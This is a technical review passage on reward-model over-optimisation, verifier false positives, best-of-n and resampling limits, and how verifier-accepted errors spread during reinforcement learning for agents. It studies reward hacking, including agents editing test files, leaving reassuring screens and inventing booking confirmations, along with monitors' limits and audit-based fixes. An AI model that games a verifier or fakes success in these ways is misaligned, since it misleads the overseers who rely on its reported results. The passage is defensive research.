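An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty gives no protection against such errors, because a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original policy.

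Suppose the learned score's error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion outputs. If the optimised policy produces such errors once in a thousand outputs instead, its average score increases by at least about 1, but its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.001 × log(1,000,000), or roughly 0.01 nats. The policy behaves as before in the other 999 of 1,000 cases, so true quality may hardly improve. If the probability were e^(−x), the same change would require a KL divergence of about 1 nat. For the same gain in average score, raising the error threshold further reduces the divergence required in the heavy-tailed case, while in the light-tailed case it stays near 1 nat.

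When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, optimisation improves quality, and if quality has no upper limit, it grows without limit as developers relax the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found no clear sign of heavy tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found little to exploit. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have increased the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average score by less than 0.03.

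So heavy tails probably don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence between error and quality, and show that a little dependence is enough to change the outcome. In their example, quality follows a standard normal distribution. Outputs with quality between −1 and 1 get a random error with variance 4, and all others get the correct score. The error averages zero at every level of quality.

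Yet nearly all very high scores go to mediocre outputs. About one output in 800 is a mediocre one that scores above 6, while only one in a billion has a quality above 6. As the required score rises, the average quality of the outputs that meet it stops improving. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is actually 1, because the better mediocre outputs need the smallest upward error to reach a high score. There would be no such ceiling if the noise were independent and light-tailed.

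Dependence between quality and error isn't always harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) covers a case in which the two are jointly normal and can be correlated. In that case, quality keeps rising with the score, even though the correlation between quality and score vanishes among the highest-scoring outputs.

### Four shapes of curve

The rise and fall is only one possible result. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, sort outputs by their score and describe each by its percentile u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If r(u) is the true reward at that percentile, best-of-n has an expected true reward of

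∫ r(u) × n u^(n − 1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

As n grows, the factor n u^(n − 1) shifts the weight towards u = 1. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how the true reward changes along the ranking.

Suppose 39% of an agent's attempts at a task succeed, 60% are ordinary failures, and 1% are failures that look convincing. The table gives the true success rate under best-of-n for four invented verifiers.

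| Attempts | All scores too high by the same amount | Convincing failures ranked first | Ordinary failures ranked above successes | Ordinary failures ranked above all but the best 1% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 63% | 62% | 16% | 17% |
| 4 | 86% | 83% | 3% | 6% |
| 8 | 98% | 91% | under 1% | 8% |
| 64 | 100% | 53% | under 1% | 47% |
| 256 | 100% | 8% | under 1% | 92% |

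A constant error does no harm here either, because it doesn't change the ranking. Ranking the convincing failures first produces the rise and fall that Khalaf and colleagues call reward hacking. If the overrated attempts are common, the decline begins immediately. In the last column, extra attempts hurt until there are enough to include one of the best 1%, a pattern the paper calls reward grokking.

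The verifier behind the second column of results could look excellent in an ordinary test, because the usual measures average over all attempts and the damaging error affects only one attempt in a hundred. If the verifier scores ordinary failures 0, successes 0.98 and convincing failures 0.99, its AUC is 0.98 and its expected calibration error (ECE) is about 0.002.

Calibration prevents a decline under best-of-n if it holds at every score within each task. The selected attempt's chance of success then equals its score, and the highest of n scores never falls as n grows. Training removes this guarantee because it changes the attempts. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the same problem in models that verify their own work.

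Khalaf and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt. Their artificial verifier scored responses correctly up to a chosen percentile and ranked those above it in reverse. They also claim that no bounded true reward can produce more than one turning point. This is true if the true reward changes direction at most once along the ranking, but it is wrong in general. Suppose that, in the second column of results, one attempt in 10,000 is a success that outscores even the convincing failures, and the share of convincing failures is smaller by the same amount. The success rate then rises to 91% at 8 attempts, falls to about 5% at 500 and climbs back to 99% at 50,000.

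Distance from the original policy is a poor measure of the harm from over-optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a small example in which the learned score overestimates performance more for the policy that moves less, because that policy moves towards the overrated output. If an agent already produces an overrated output half the time, producing it every time requires a KL divergence from the original policy of only log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

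### Evidence since 2022

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train the language model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. The trained model implies a reward, β log [π(y) / π₀(y)], where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the trained and original models assign to response y, and β controls how far the trained model may move from the original.

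Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods on summarising Reddit posts. They used models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. The models' win rate rose and then fell as the allowed KL divergence grew. When the allowed divergence was large, the models did best after only a quarter of the training data. Correcting for the length of the summaries did not remove the effect. The law for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but so did a quadratic curve in d, the form that Gao and colleagues use for best-of-n. The results therefore do not establish which formula is correct.

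Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a model in which the quality of each response is an independent normal variable with standard deviation σ. If a policy may move by K nats and its reward model learned from M comparisons, the gain is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

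where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from the data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. However cleverly the policy uses them, it can't do better than pick the best relevant one.

Aouad and colleagues tested this by treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and sampled up to 8,192 attempts per prompt. The highest gain from best-of-n closely followed the square root of log M, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. Both fits imply steeply diminishing returns from data, and squaring the number of comparisons raises the theoretical limit by only about 41%. Ten times as many comparisons justify moving another 2.3 nats from the original model, which for best-of-n means about ten times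 as many attempts.

Later experiments also support the finding that the decline comes later, or not at all, with a stronger judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model whose score on an independent medical benchmark peaked at training step 200 when GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger judge, the model kept improving until the end of training.

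### Do the assumptions hold for verifiers of agents?

Most of these results concern reward models with unbounded scores, short texts and simulated judges, whereas a verifier of agents' work typically assigns a probability of success to a long trajectory.

Because that probability lies between 0 and 1, its errors can't be heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues mention bounded rewards as a way to prevent the catastrophic case. Bounding the score protects training that maximises the average score, but it doesn't help best-of-n, because mapping an unbounded score to the range from 0 to 1 leaves the ranking unchanged. Developers also lose this protection if they train on the log-odds instead of the probability. The table of four verifiers shows that a bounded score can still lead to an almost complete collapse.

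A bounded error limits how quickly a score can become misleading. Wahi shows that the average overestimate can grow by at most M√(KL/2), where M is now the width of the range of possible errors. If the score lies between 0 and 1 and the true outcome is 0 or 1, M is 2. A policy that moves by 0.02 nats can add at most 20 percentage points to the overestimate. At half a nat, the limit reaches 100 points and is no longer useful, and best-of-4 can move the policy further than half a nat.

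The curve has a different shape when each attempt either succeeds or fails. A success rate must stay between 0% and 100%, but Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula eventually falls without limit, so it can fit only part of the curve. The early rise also differs, because with a perfect verifier, an agent that succeeds with probability p on each attempt reaches a success rate of 1 − (1 − p)^n, which approaches its maximum much faster than the square root of log n grows. Rafailov and colleagues' fit to win rates suggests that the formula for reinforcement learning can still describe a bounded outcome over a limited range, but separate evidence is needed to show whether it describes agents' success rates.

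Independent noise is even less harmful when the outcome is discrete. Suppose a raw score is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, plus normal noise with variance v. By Bayes' rule, a score of s multiplies the odds of success by exp[(2s − 1)/(2v)], so a higher score always means better odds. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time and v is 1, a score of 1 means a 41% chance of success and a score of 3 means an 84% chance. If the success rate falls under heavy selection, developers should therefore look for a systematic error at the top of the scale or heavy-tailed noise in the raw score. With a pass-or-fail verdict, all accepted attempts tie, so extra attempts no longer favour the most overrated ones, but training can still make failures that the verifier accepts more common.

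Testing against real outcomes avoids a weakness of the original experiment. Gao and colleagues note that their simulated judge, the gold model, and the models trained on it may make correlated errors, and that using a simulated judge can't show how labels differ from what people want. Reddy M and Karmakar used short computer programs in place of agents' outputs, ran each program to measure its true quality, and trained simple verifiers on surface features of the code. In a small programming language, the quality of the selected programs peaked at around 512 attempts and then fell, while the verifier's score kept rising. In a richer language, results with a weak verifier levelled off without a significant decline, and results with a stronger verifier were still improving at 4,096 attempts.

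They also had language models judge Python programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and checked the verdicts by running tests. On 13% of the problems where the programs differed in quality, the weaker judge gave at least one of 32 ordinary attempts a score of 0.8 or more even though that program passed at most 20% of the tests. Nobody had instructed the model to deceive the judge. Over-optimisation can occur with real outcomes, but where it begins depends on the task and the verifier, so developers can't take that point from Gao and colleagues' curves.

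Open-ended actions are the largest departure from the original setting. A chat model can only write a response, whereas an agent may also change the evidence the verifier sees, for instance by editing a test file or leaving a reassuring page on the screen. This allows the adversarial effects that Gao and colleagues excluded. A given KL divergence also means something different for a trajectory, because it is summed over all the agent's actions. A hundred actions that each change slightly, by about 0.06 nats, add up to 6.25 nats, but the same total in a single action is enough to turn something the agent did once in 500 attempts into something it does almost every time.

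Selection and training also differ in which exploits they can find. Best-of-n can only return something the agent already does, so with 16 samples it will almost never find an exploit that occurs once in a million attempts. Training can make a rare action more and more common until the agent usually takes it. A verifier that works well for best-of-n may therefore fail as a reward, as the Claude-data verifier did.

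Direct evidence on trajectories is mixed. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a deliberately weakened verifier gave a score of 0.94 at the end of training, while the true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. In *CriticHack* (2026), by contrast, robot policies learned from a fixed verifier's probability of success. Over six training runs, true success rose by 15.8 percentage points, and the robots did not handle the wrong object more often. The verifier had an advantage, because its training data included attempts by policies already optimised against learned rewards and so probably covered many of the failures that such training produces. *CriticHack* measured only one length of training, so it can't show where a decline would begin. According to the survey *No Free Checker* (2026), robotics researchers have hardly studied how far a policy can be optimised against a learned verifier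 before the score stops tracking performance on the task.

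## What happens when attempts are repeated until the verifier approves?

Best-of-n fixes the number of attempts in advance. A developer can instead let the agent retry until the verifier accepts an attempt, and use that attempt, which researchers call resampling. This can get good work even from a weak agent if the verifier never accepts a failure. An agent that succeeds 2% of the time, for example, needs about 50 attempts on average to succeed once. But when the verifier sometimes accepts failures, the accepted attempt may be one of them, and allowing more attempts doesn't make that less likely.

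### One task, then two

Let t and f again be the verifier's true and false positive rates, and let p be the agent's chance of success on a particular task. The verifier correctly accepts an attempt with probability pt, wrongly accepts it with probability (1 − p)f, and otherwise rejects it. After a rejection, the agent starts again from the same position, so the chance that the accepted attempt is correct equals the verifier's precision on that task, however many attempts were made.

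Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of ending up with a correct accepted attempt when the agent may make at most n independent attempts:

success rate = precision × [1 − (1 − s)^n],

where s = pt + (1 − p)f is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts. The second factor is the chance that it accepts anything at all. This factor approaches 1 as n grows, so the success rate approaches the precision and stops there.

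Across several tasks, retrying makes acceptances less reliable. Suppose a verifier accepts correct attempts 80% of the time (t = 0.8) and incorrect ones 10% of the time (f = 0.1), and an agent solves one task 80% of the time and another 2% of the time. The verifier's precision is then 97% on the easy task and 14% on the hard one. The table gives averages over the two tasks.

| Attempts allowed | An attempt is accepted | Accepted and right | Accepted but wrong | Share of acceptances that are right |
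|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 33% | 6% | 85% |
| 2 | 55% | 44% | 11% | 81% |
| 4 | 69% | 51% | 18% | 74% |
| 8 | 81% | 53% | 28% | 65% |
| 16 | 93% | 54% | 38% | 59% |
| No limit | 100% | 56% | 44% | 56% |

When the agent gets one attempt at each task, most acceptances come from the easy task, because the verifier rejects nearly every attempt at the hard one. With unlimited attempts, both tasks end in an acceptance, but the accepted attempt at the hard task is usually wrong. Retrying solves more tasks, but after the fourth attempt nearly all the additional acceptances are errors.

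Rejecting successes does little harm if the verifier never accepts a failure, since the agent only has to make more attempts. If the verifier sometimes accepts failures, rejecting successes also lowers the limit. In this example, if t fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the precision on the hard task would fall from 14% to 8%.

### The cost of a wrong answer

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gave the first full statement of this limit. The study used two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, with the original tests as the verifier and much larger sets of tests to judge whether solutions were actually correct. Even with unlimited attempts, some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because GPT-4o was right more often than the weaker models' accepted solutions were.

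Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts a developer should allow. They assumed that a correct solution earns 1 point, a wrong one loses a fixed number of points, giving no solution earns nothing, and extra attempts carry no penalty. Even so, the best number of attempts was often below 10. When a wrong solution lost 4 points, the best number was 5 or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero, meaning that the developer should not use the model at all.

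This is because each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. If a wrong answer loses c points, another attempt is worthwhile only if an answer accepted on that attempt would be correct with a probability above c / (1 + c). In the two-task example, the best limit is three attempts when the penalty is 1 point and one attempt when it is 4. When the penalty is 8, the agent should not try.

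An appendix to the paper contains a similar model with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Llama solved 58% of the problems 87% of the time and the other 42% only 13% of the time, and the tests accepted a quarter of the wrong solutions. These values imply that a solution accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third.

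How quickly the errors build up depends on the model. They rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models, for which the best number of attempts could be far higher. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also studied only coding tasks, checked by human-written tests, and assumed that these tests never reject a correct solution, whereas verifiers of agents' work often reject correct work.

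A similar problem arises in mathematics when the check covers only the final answer. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions that ended in the right answer, and many contained faulty reasoning. Neither best-of-n nor more elaborate searches made such solutions noticeably rarer.

### Stronger agents and harder tasks

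Stroebl and colleagues mostly use "false positive" for the share of accepted solutions that are wrong, which is higher for weaker models. The false positive rate f is instead the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, and it is higher for stronger models. Iyengar found that f ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o with the original HumanEval tests. Both patterns can hold because a stronger model produces fewer wrong solutions, even though the tests accept a larger share of them. For example, if the weak model succeeded 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accepted every correct solution, 88% of the weak model's accepted solutions would be correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's. A developer who upgrades the agent therefore has to measure f again, as WebJudge's error rates on GPT-5 and Fara-7B also suggest.

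Adjusting the threshold may be enough to stop a verifier that gives a score from accepting more errors from a larger model, though a test suite has no threshold to adjust. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong mathematics answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from its 8-billion-parameter counterpart, because the larger model's answers scored higher overall. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 reward models accepted more of the larger model's errors, which is what chance would produce.

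A verifier can also lower the success rate when the agent has only one attempt. Iyengar analysed 22 attempts by a coding agent at each of 492 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, with each attempt scored by a language model. Submitting one attempt without a check solved 32.5% of the tasks. Submitting it only if its score reached 0.5 solved 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no other attempt to submit. The best policy was no threshold for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

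Retrying until acceptance also spends most of the effort on the least promising tasks. In the two-task example, the agent needs 1.5 attempts on average to get an acceptance on the easy task and 8.8 on the hard one, so the hard task takes up 85% of all attempts. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, examines how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many tasks. If k attempts have already been assigned to a task, one more adds

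p(1 − p)^k

to the chance that at least one succeeds. This is highest at p = 1/(k + 1), so a fifth attempt is most useful on a task that the agent solves 20% of the time. A task it solves 2% of the time gains less than a quarter as much.

Yet at least 13 of the 221 papers that Bae surveyed give the hardest tasks the most attempts, including the paper by Park and colleagues, whose formula appeared earlier. Such rules are close to the best possible when the model solves most tasks, but on hard sets of tasks the best of them achieved at most 13% of the available gain. Bae raised the share of tasks solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27% with a reliable verifier and a related model's past results on the same tasks. The gain almost disappeared when the verifier accepted 5% of failed attempts, a lower rate than any judge achieved on the external trajectories of CUAVerifierBench.

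### When the highest score wins

If a verifier gives graded scores, a developer can keep the highest-scoring attempt instead of the first acceptable one. Iyengar proves that as the number of attempts grows, the success rate approaches the precision at the very top of the score range. That can be higher or lower than the average precision among accepted attempts. On the competition problems of MATH-500, choosing the answer scored highest by Weaver, a combination of many weaker verifiers, gave 86–93% correct answers, compared with about 81% when language-model judges accepted or rejected each answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method gave only about 43%, less than a single judge's verdict. On the coding agent's attempts, taking the highest score beat every fixed threshold when there were two or more attempts to choose from.

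*ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) proves that retrying until acceptance outperforms best-of-n for the same amount of computing, but that both approach the same accuracy as computing increases. It also shows that results with few attempts generally can't predict results with many. This fits with Iyengar's limit, because results from a large pool depend on how the verifier behaves at its very highest scores, which rarely appear in a small pool.

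A single failed trajectory with a very high score can spoil a selection, as the convincing failures did in the earlier table of four verifiers. Shum and colleagues trained versions of their coding verifier on different amounts of data. As the pool grew to 32 attempts, versions trained on more than 20,000 examples generally selected better, while some trained on fewer than 5,000 got worse. Shum and colleagues suggest that a larger pool is more likely to include a trajectory unlike anything in the training data, which a poorly trained verifier may overrate. The best-of-n law describes this decline, which appeared here with far fewer attempts than in the original experiments. The fully trained verifier raised one agent's success rate from 51.6% to 62.0% and a stronger agent's from 67.0% to 74.6%.

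### The gap to a perfect selector

A perfect selector would find a successful attempt whenever the pool contains one. The share of tasks with at least one success is therefore the ceiling for any selection method, and the average success rate of the attempts is what random selection would achieve. The share of the gap that a verifier closes is

(selected − average) / (ceiling − average).

Several results from 2026 use the LLM-as-a-Verifier method of Kwok and colleagues. A language model reads two trajectories at a time and grades each on three criteria: whether the agent met the requirements, whether the output is as expected, and whether errors remain. Averaging the grades gives each trajectory a score between 0 and 1, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one trajectory is better.

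To reduce the number of comparisons, the method first arranges the trajectories in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbours. Every trajectory appears once in first position and once in second, which offsets any preference for one position. The trajectories that do best become pivots, and each remaining trajectory is then compared only with the pivots. With 20 trajectories and two pivots, this takes 57 comparisons instead of 190. The method submits the trajectory with the highest average probability of winning.

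*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) used the method as a baseline with two coding agents, each judging its own attempts. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report by the chip company NVIDIA, applied it in the same way to one of the company's models. The tests included BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web.

| Benchmark and agent | Attempts | Average attempt | Selected attempt | Ceiling | Share of gap closed |
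|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, one attempt each by three models | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 | 75.47% | 75.85% | 82.20% | 6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 72.60% | 74.30% | 80.60% | 21% |
| Terminal-Bench V2, GPT-5.5 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| BrowseComp, Nemotron 3.5 Super | 3 | 71.5% | 79.8% | about 83% | about 70% |

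On bug fixing, the verifier closes at most a quarter of the gap. The gain for MiniMax-M2.7 is smaller than the variation between runs. In the top row, the best of the three models alone succeeded 76.8% of the time, so running all three and selecting among them gained only 1.4 points over always using that model.

The difference between benchmarks probably has to do with how well a verifier can tell from a trajectory whether the result is correct. An answer to a BrowseComp question has to satisfy several stated conditions, which a judge can check one by one, whereas a bug fix has to pass tests that neither the agent nor the verifier has seen.

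The ceiling may also be too high a standard. Tests that are too specific may accept one of two correct fixes and reject the other, and no verifier could predict which. Tests that are too lax raise the ceiling by counting some failures as successes, and more attempts give a failure more chances to pass. In mathematics experiments by Wang and colleagues, faulty solutions inflated this kind of ceiling more than they inflated any other measure.

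### Finer scores and repeated judging

Kwok and colleagues measured how often their verifier gave the higher score to the successful one of two Terminal-Bench trajectories. Averaging over a 20-step scale raised this accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Each of the three criteria alone gave 75.2–76.4%, and all three together gave 78.3%.

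Finer scores help by revealing preferences that rounding would hide, but some of those preferences are wrong. In the slow-query example described earlier, Kwok and colleagues repeated the comparison 100 times. A judge that gave whole grades from 1 to 5 ranked the successful attempt higher 12 times and tied the two attempts 88 times. Averaging over the same five grades gave 69 correct rankings and 31 wrong ones, and the 20-step scale gave 77 correct and 23 wrong. If the whole-grade judge had broken its ties by coin toss, it would have been right about 56 times, so the finer scale is an improvement, but a smaller one than the disappearance of ties might suggest.

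Averaging K independent evaluations reduces the variance from random errors to 1/K of that of a single evaluation, but it does not reduce any error that all the evaluations share. Kwok and colleagues found that the gains shrank as K rose, and they attributed this to shared errors on harder examples.

Using different models as judges doesn't fully solve this either. Iyengar analysed verdicts from eight language-model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, and a third of the answers were each accepted by at least six judges. A single judge is likely to accept such an answer, and a majority vote is nearly certain to. Suppose 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of being accepted in any one verdict, and the other 40% each have a 5% chance. A single verdict then accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, while a majority of very many verdicts accepts 60%. If the judges always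 agree on correct answers and accept 90% of them, and 40% of all answers are correct, the vote lowers precision from 56% to 50%.

Taking a vote over more verdicts lowers precision exactly when it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. On MATH-500, going from one verdict to nine multiplied wrong acceptances by 1.05 and correct ones by 1.03, and the success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, wrong acceptances fell by a quarter and correct ones rose by 7%, and with 64 attempts per question the extra verdicts raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points. Whether more verdicts are worth the extra compute therefore depends on the task, and a small labelled sample is enough to find out.

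### Choosing steps instead of whole attempts

All these methods assume that the agent can make several complete attempts without consequences. On a benchmark, each attempt runs in its own copy of the environment. On a user's computer there is only one environment, as Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*. Even making the attempts one after another seems impractical there, because an agent that tries three times to book a table may end up with three reservations.

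Bhandari and colleagues therefore select one action at a time. At each turn the agent proposes four or eight actions, a second model picks one, and only that one is carried out. This improved success rates on Terminal-Bench by 5–10%. However, the second model was better at these tasks than the agent, so part of the gain may come from its greater ability rather than from having several actions to choose from.

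SWE-VERIFIER uses a small model with 4 billion parameters to score each action that a coding agent proposes. If the score is high enough, the agent takes the action. Only if the score is too low does the agent propose alternatives, and the small model chooses among them. To train this model, Zou and colleagues collected contrasting actions from stronger and weaker agents, ran each one, and had GPT-5.6 grade the results.

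The method intervened at fewer than 4% of steps. It raised MiniMax-M2.7's success rate from 75.47% to 77.20% and cost 9% more than running the agent alone, excluding the cost of running the small model. Selecting among three whole attempts reached 75.85% at 3.5 times the cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the two methods had almost the same success rate, at 74.27% and 74.30%, but selecting whole attempts cost nearly four times as much. Choosing steps also changes what the agent does next, so the success rate is no longer limited by a fixed pool of attempts.

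## How do accepted errors spread when an agent is trained on verdicts?

Retrying until the verifier approves doesn't change the agent, but training on the verdicts does, because each accepted attempt makes similar attempts more likely. If the verifier accepts a failed attempt, the agent learns to fail in that way more often. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when this makes the agent worse. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward.

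Their theory divides everything an agent might do into correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Correct responses and accepted errors both earn a reward of 1, and rejected responses earn 0. The average reward is therefore the share of responses that the verifier accepts, however many of them are wrong. This invented example shows how reward can rise while correctness falls:

| | Before training | After training |
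|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 40% | 35% |
| Accepted errors | 10% | 50% |
| Rejected responses | 50% | 15% |
| Average reward | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Share of accepted responses that are errors | 20% | 59% |

A developer who saw only the reward would think that training had gone very well.

### When more reward means less correctness

Let a be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and e the share of accepted responses that are errors. The agent is then correct on a share a(1 − e) of its attempts. If a small training step changes a by Δa and e by Δe,

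change in correctness ≈ (1 − e)Δa − aΔe.

Reward therefore rises while correctness falls when Δa is positive and

aΔe > (1 − e)Δa.

In the example, a starts at 0.5 and e at 0.2. If acceptance rises by 1 percentage point and e stays the same, correctness rises by 0.8 points. If e also rises by 2 points, that subtracts 0.5 × 2 = 1 point, so correctness falls by about 0.2 points overall. The share of errors can grow here by up to 1.6 points for each point of acceptance gained without making the agent worse.

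### Two forces that enlarge the share of errors

Accepted errors reinforce themselves. Each update makes the model more likely to produce responses like those the verifier accepted, so if 20% of these are errors, 20% of the update reinforces errors. As errors become a larger share of the accepted responses, more of each update reinforces them.

When an agent learns from correct work, it can also become more likely to make errors that the verifier accepts, because the same parameters produce all of its responses. Successful bookings, for example, usually end with a confirmation message, while rejected attempts often don't. Training that makes such messages more common may also make invented confirmations more common. Moya and colleagues call this effect leakage. It can also work against errors, as when the agent learns to press the final button on the booking page, which raises the probability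 of real bookings more than that of invented ones.

The formula for both forces uses C for correct responses, E for accepted errors and R for rejected responses. For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability. This is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would increase that probability fastest, relative to its current size. The logarithm of the ratio of accepted errors to correct responses then changes at the rate

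a(1 − a) × [(s_E − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + e‖s_E − s_C‖²].

The dot product measures leakage. It is positive if favouring correct responses over rejected ones also favours errors over correct responses. The last term measures self-reinforcement, which is never negative and is proportional to e if the directions stay the same. The share of errors grows exactly when the sum in the square brackets is positive.

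In the simplest case, the agent has one possible response of each kind and a separate parameter for each. Leakage is then −1 and self-reinforcement is 2e, where e is the share of accepted responses that are errors. The two sum to −0.6 when e is 20%, so e shrinks, and to +0.2 when e is 60%, so e grows. Whichever accepted response is more common at the start increases its share relative to the other, although both earn the same reward.

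The tipping point can differ when responses share parameters. Moya and colleagues simulated a small policy whose verifier accepted two thirds of its responses at the start. When 10% of the accepted responses were errors, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell. At 50%, it fell from the beginning.

They then kept the starting share at 30% and changed only the rejected responses, which altered the leakage. Correctness soon began to fall when leakage was positive, but kept rising when it was strongly negative. Knowing how many accepted responses were wrong was therefore not enough to predict whether the errors would spread.

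### What the verdicts cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues also ask whether a monitor could detect the problem during training. They let the monitor see every prompt, response, verdict and parameter update, but give it no other information about correctness. They prove that, from this record alone, no monitor can

- tell whether accepted errors exist
- reliably tell which accepted responses are errors
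- guarantee to make errors rarer without also making correct responses rarer.

The proof compares situations that produce the same verdicts. Suppose a verifier accepts restaurant bookings made through either Resy or OpenTable. Anna wants only Resy bookings, Ben wants only OpenTable bookings, and Carla is happy with either. Training uses only the verdicts, so it is the same whichever user the agent is meant to serve.

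The verifier gives the same verdicts for Anna, Ben and Carla, so an alarm that warns of accepted errors for Anna will go off just as often for Carla, who has none. A monitor that labels a Resy booking as correct is right for Anna but wrong for Ben. An update that makes OpenTable bookings rarer removes errors for Anna, but for Ben it removes correct responses. More verdicts from the same verifier would not help, because they would not distinguish between the users either.

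A penalty for moving away from the original policy has the same limitation. It restricts how far errors can spread but doesn't favour correct responses over errors. If training has made the agent more accurate, pulling it towards the original policy can bring errors back.

These limits depend on the monitor having no outside knowledge of correctness, which is rarely true in practice. For example, anyone who knows what a booking is can see that an empty response is not a booking. A person or a stronger model that reads the trajectories may therefore find many accepted errors, and Moya and colleagues say their results don't rule this out. Their proofs show that the monitor can't get this knowledge from the reward curve or from further statistics on the same verdicts.

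The theory also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response, but verifiers of agents' work often do. The three limits still hold in that case, because the monitor has even more possibilities to distinguish. However, a fall in accepted errors no longer guarantees a rise in correctness, because correct responses that the verifier rejects may also become less common.

Finally, the growth formula assumes that the verifier stays fixed throughout training. Developers may add tests or retrain the verifier during training, which changes the share of accepted errors even if the agent stays the same. The formula also assumes exact, very small updates, whereas real training estimates its updates from samples.

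### Correcting the training with audits

If the verdicts lack information about correctness, training needs another source of it. Moya and colleagues propose audits, which reveal the true outcome of some accepted responses. For example, someone might call the restaurant to check a booking. The method works out which parameter changes would make the errors found by the audits more common, then changes the parameters in the opposite direction.

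This push can also suppress correct responses, because they depend on the same parameters. The method therefore removes the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. Accepted responses are either correct or errors, so if the correction leaves the acceptance rate unchanged, it raises the number of accepted correct responses by as much as it lowers the number of accepted errors.

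If g is the gradient of the acceptance rate and h the gradient of the probability of an accepted error, the correction is

−λh⊥, where h⊥ = h − (g · h / ‖g‖²)g.

The factor λ sets the correction's strength. Accepted errors become rarer and correct responses more common if λ‖h⊥‖² > h · g, which means the correction outweighs the pressure towards errors from the verifier's reward. If developers audit only a random quarter of the accepted responses, they count each error they find four times. The estimate of h is then right on average, though noisier than one from a full audit.

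Moya and colleagues tested this on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a lookup table, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint in which only the last pair was correct, so a model that copied the hint produced an accepted error. The results table shows averages over five runs on new prompts after 20 rounds of training.

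| Training method | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier's reward alone | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With audits of all accepted responses | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With audits of a quarter of them | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| With audits of a quarter, full push against errors | 96.1% | 3.4% |

In the last row, the correction kept the part that changes the acceptance rate, and the final result was about as good. Removing that part mainly sped up early progress. With full auditing, the model was correct 85% of the time after five rounds when that part was removed, compared with 66% when it was kept.

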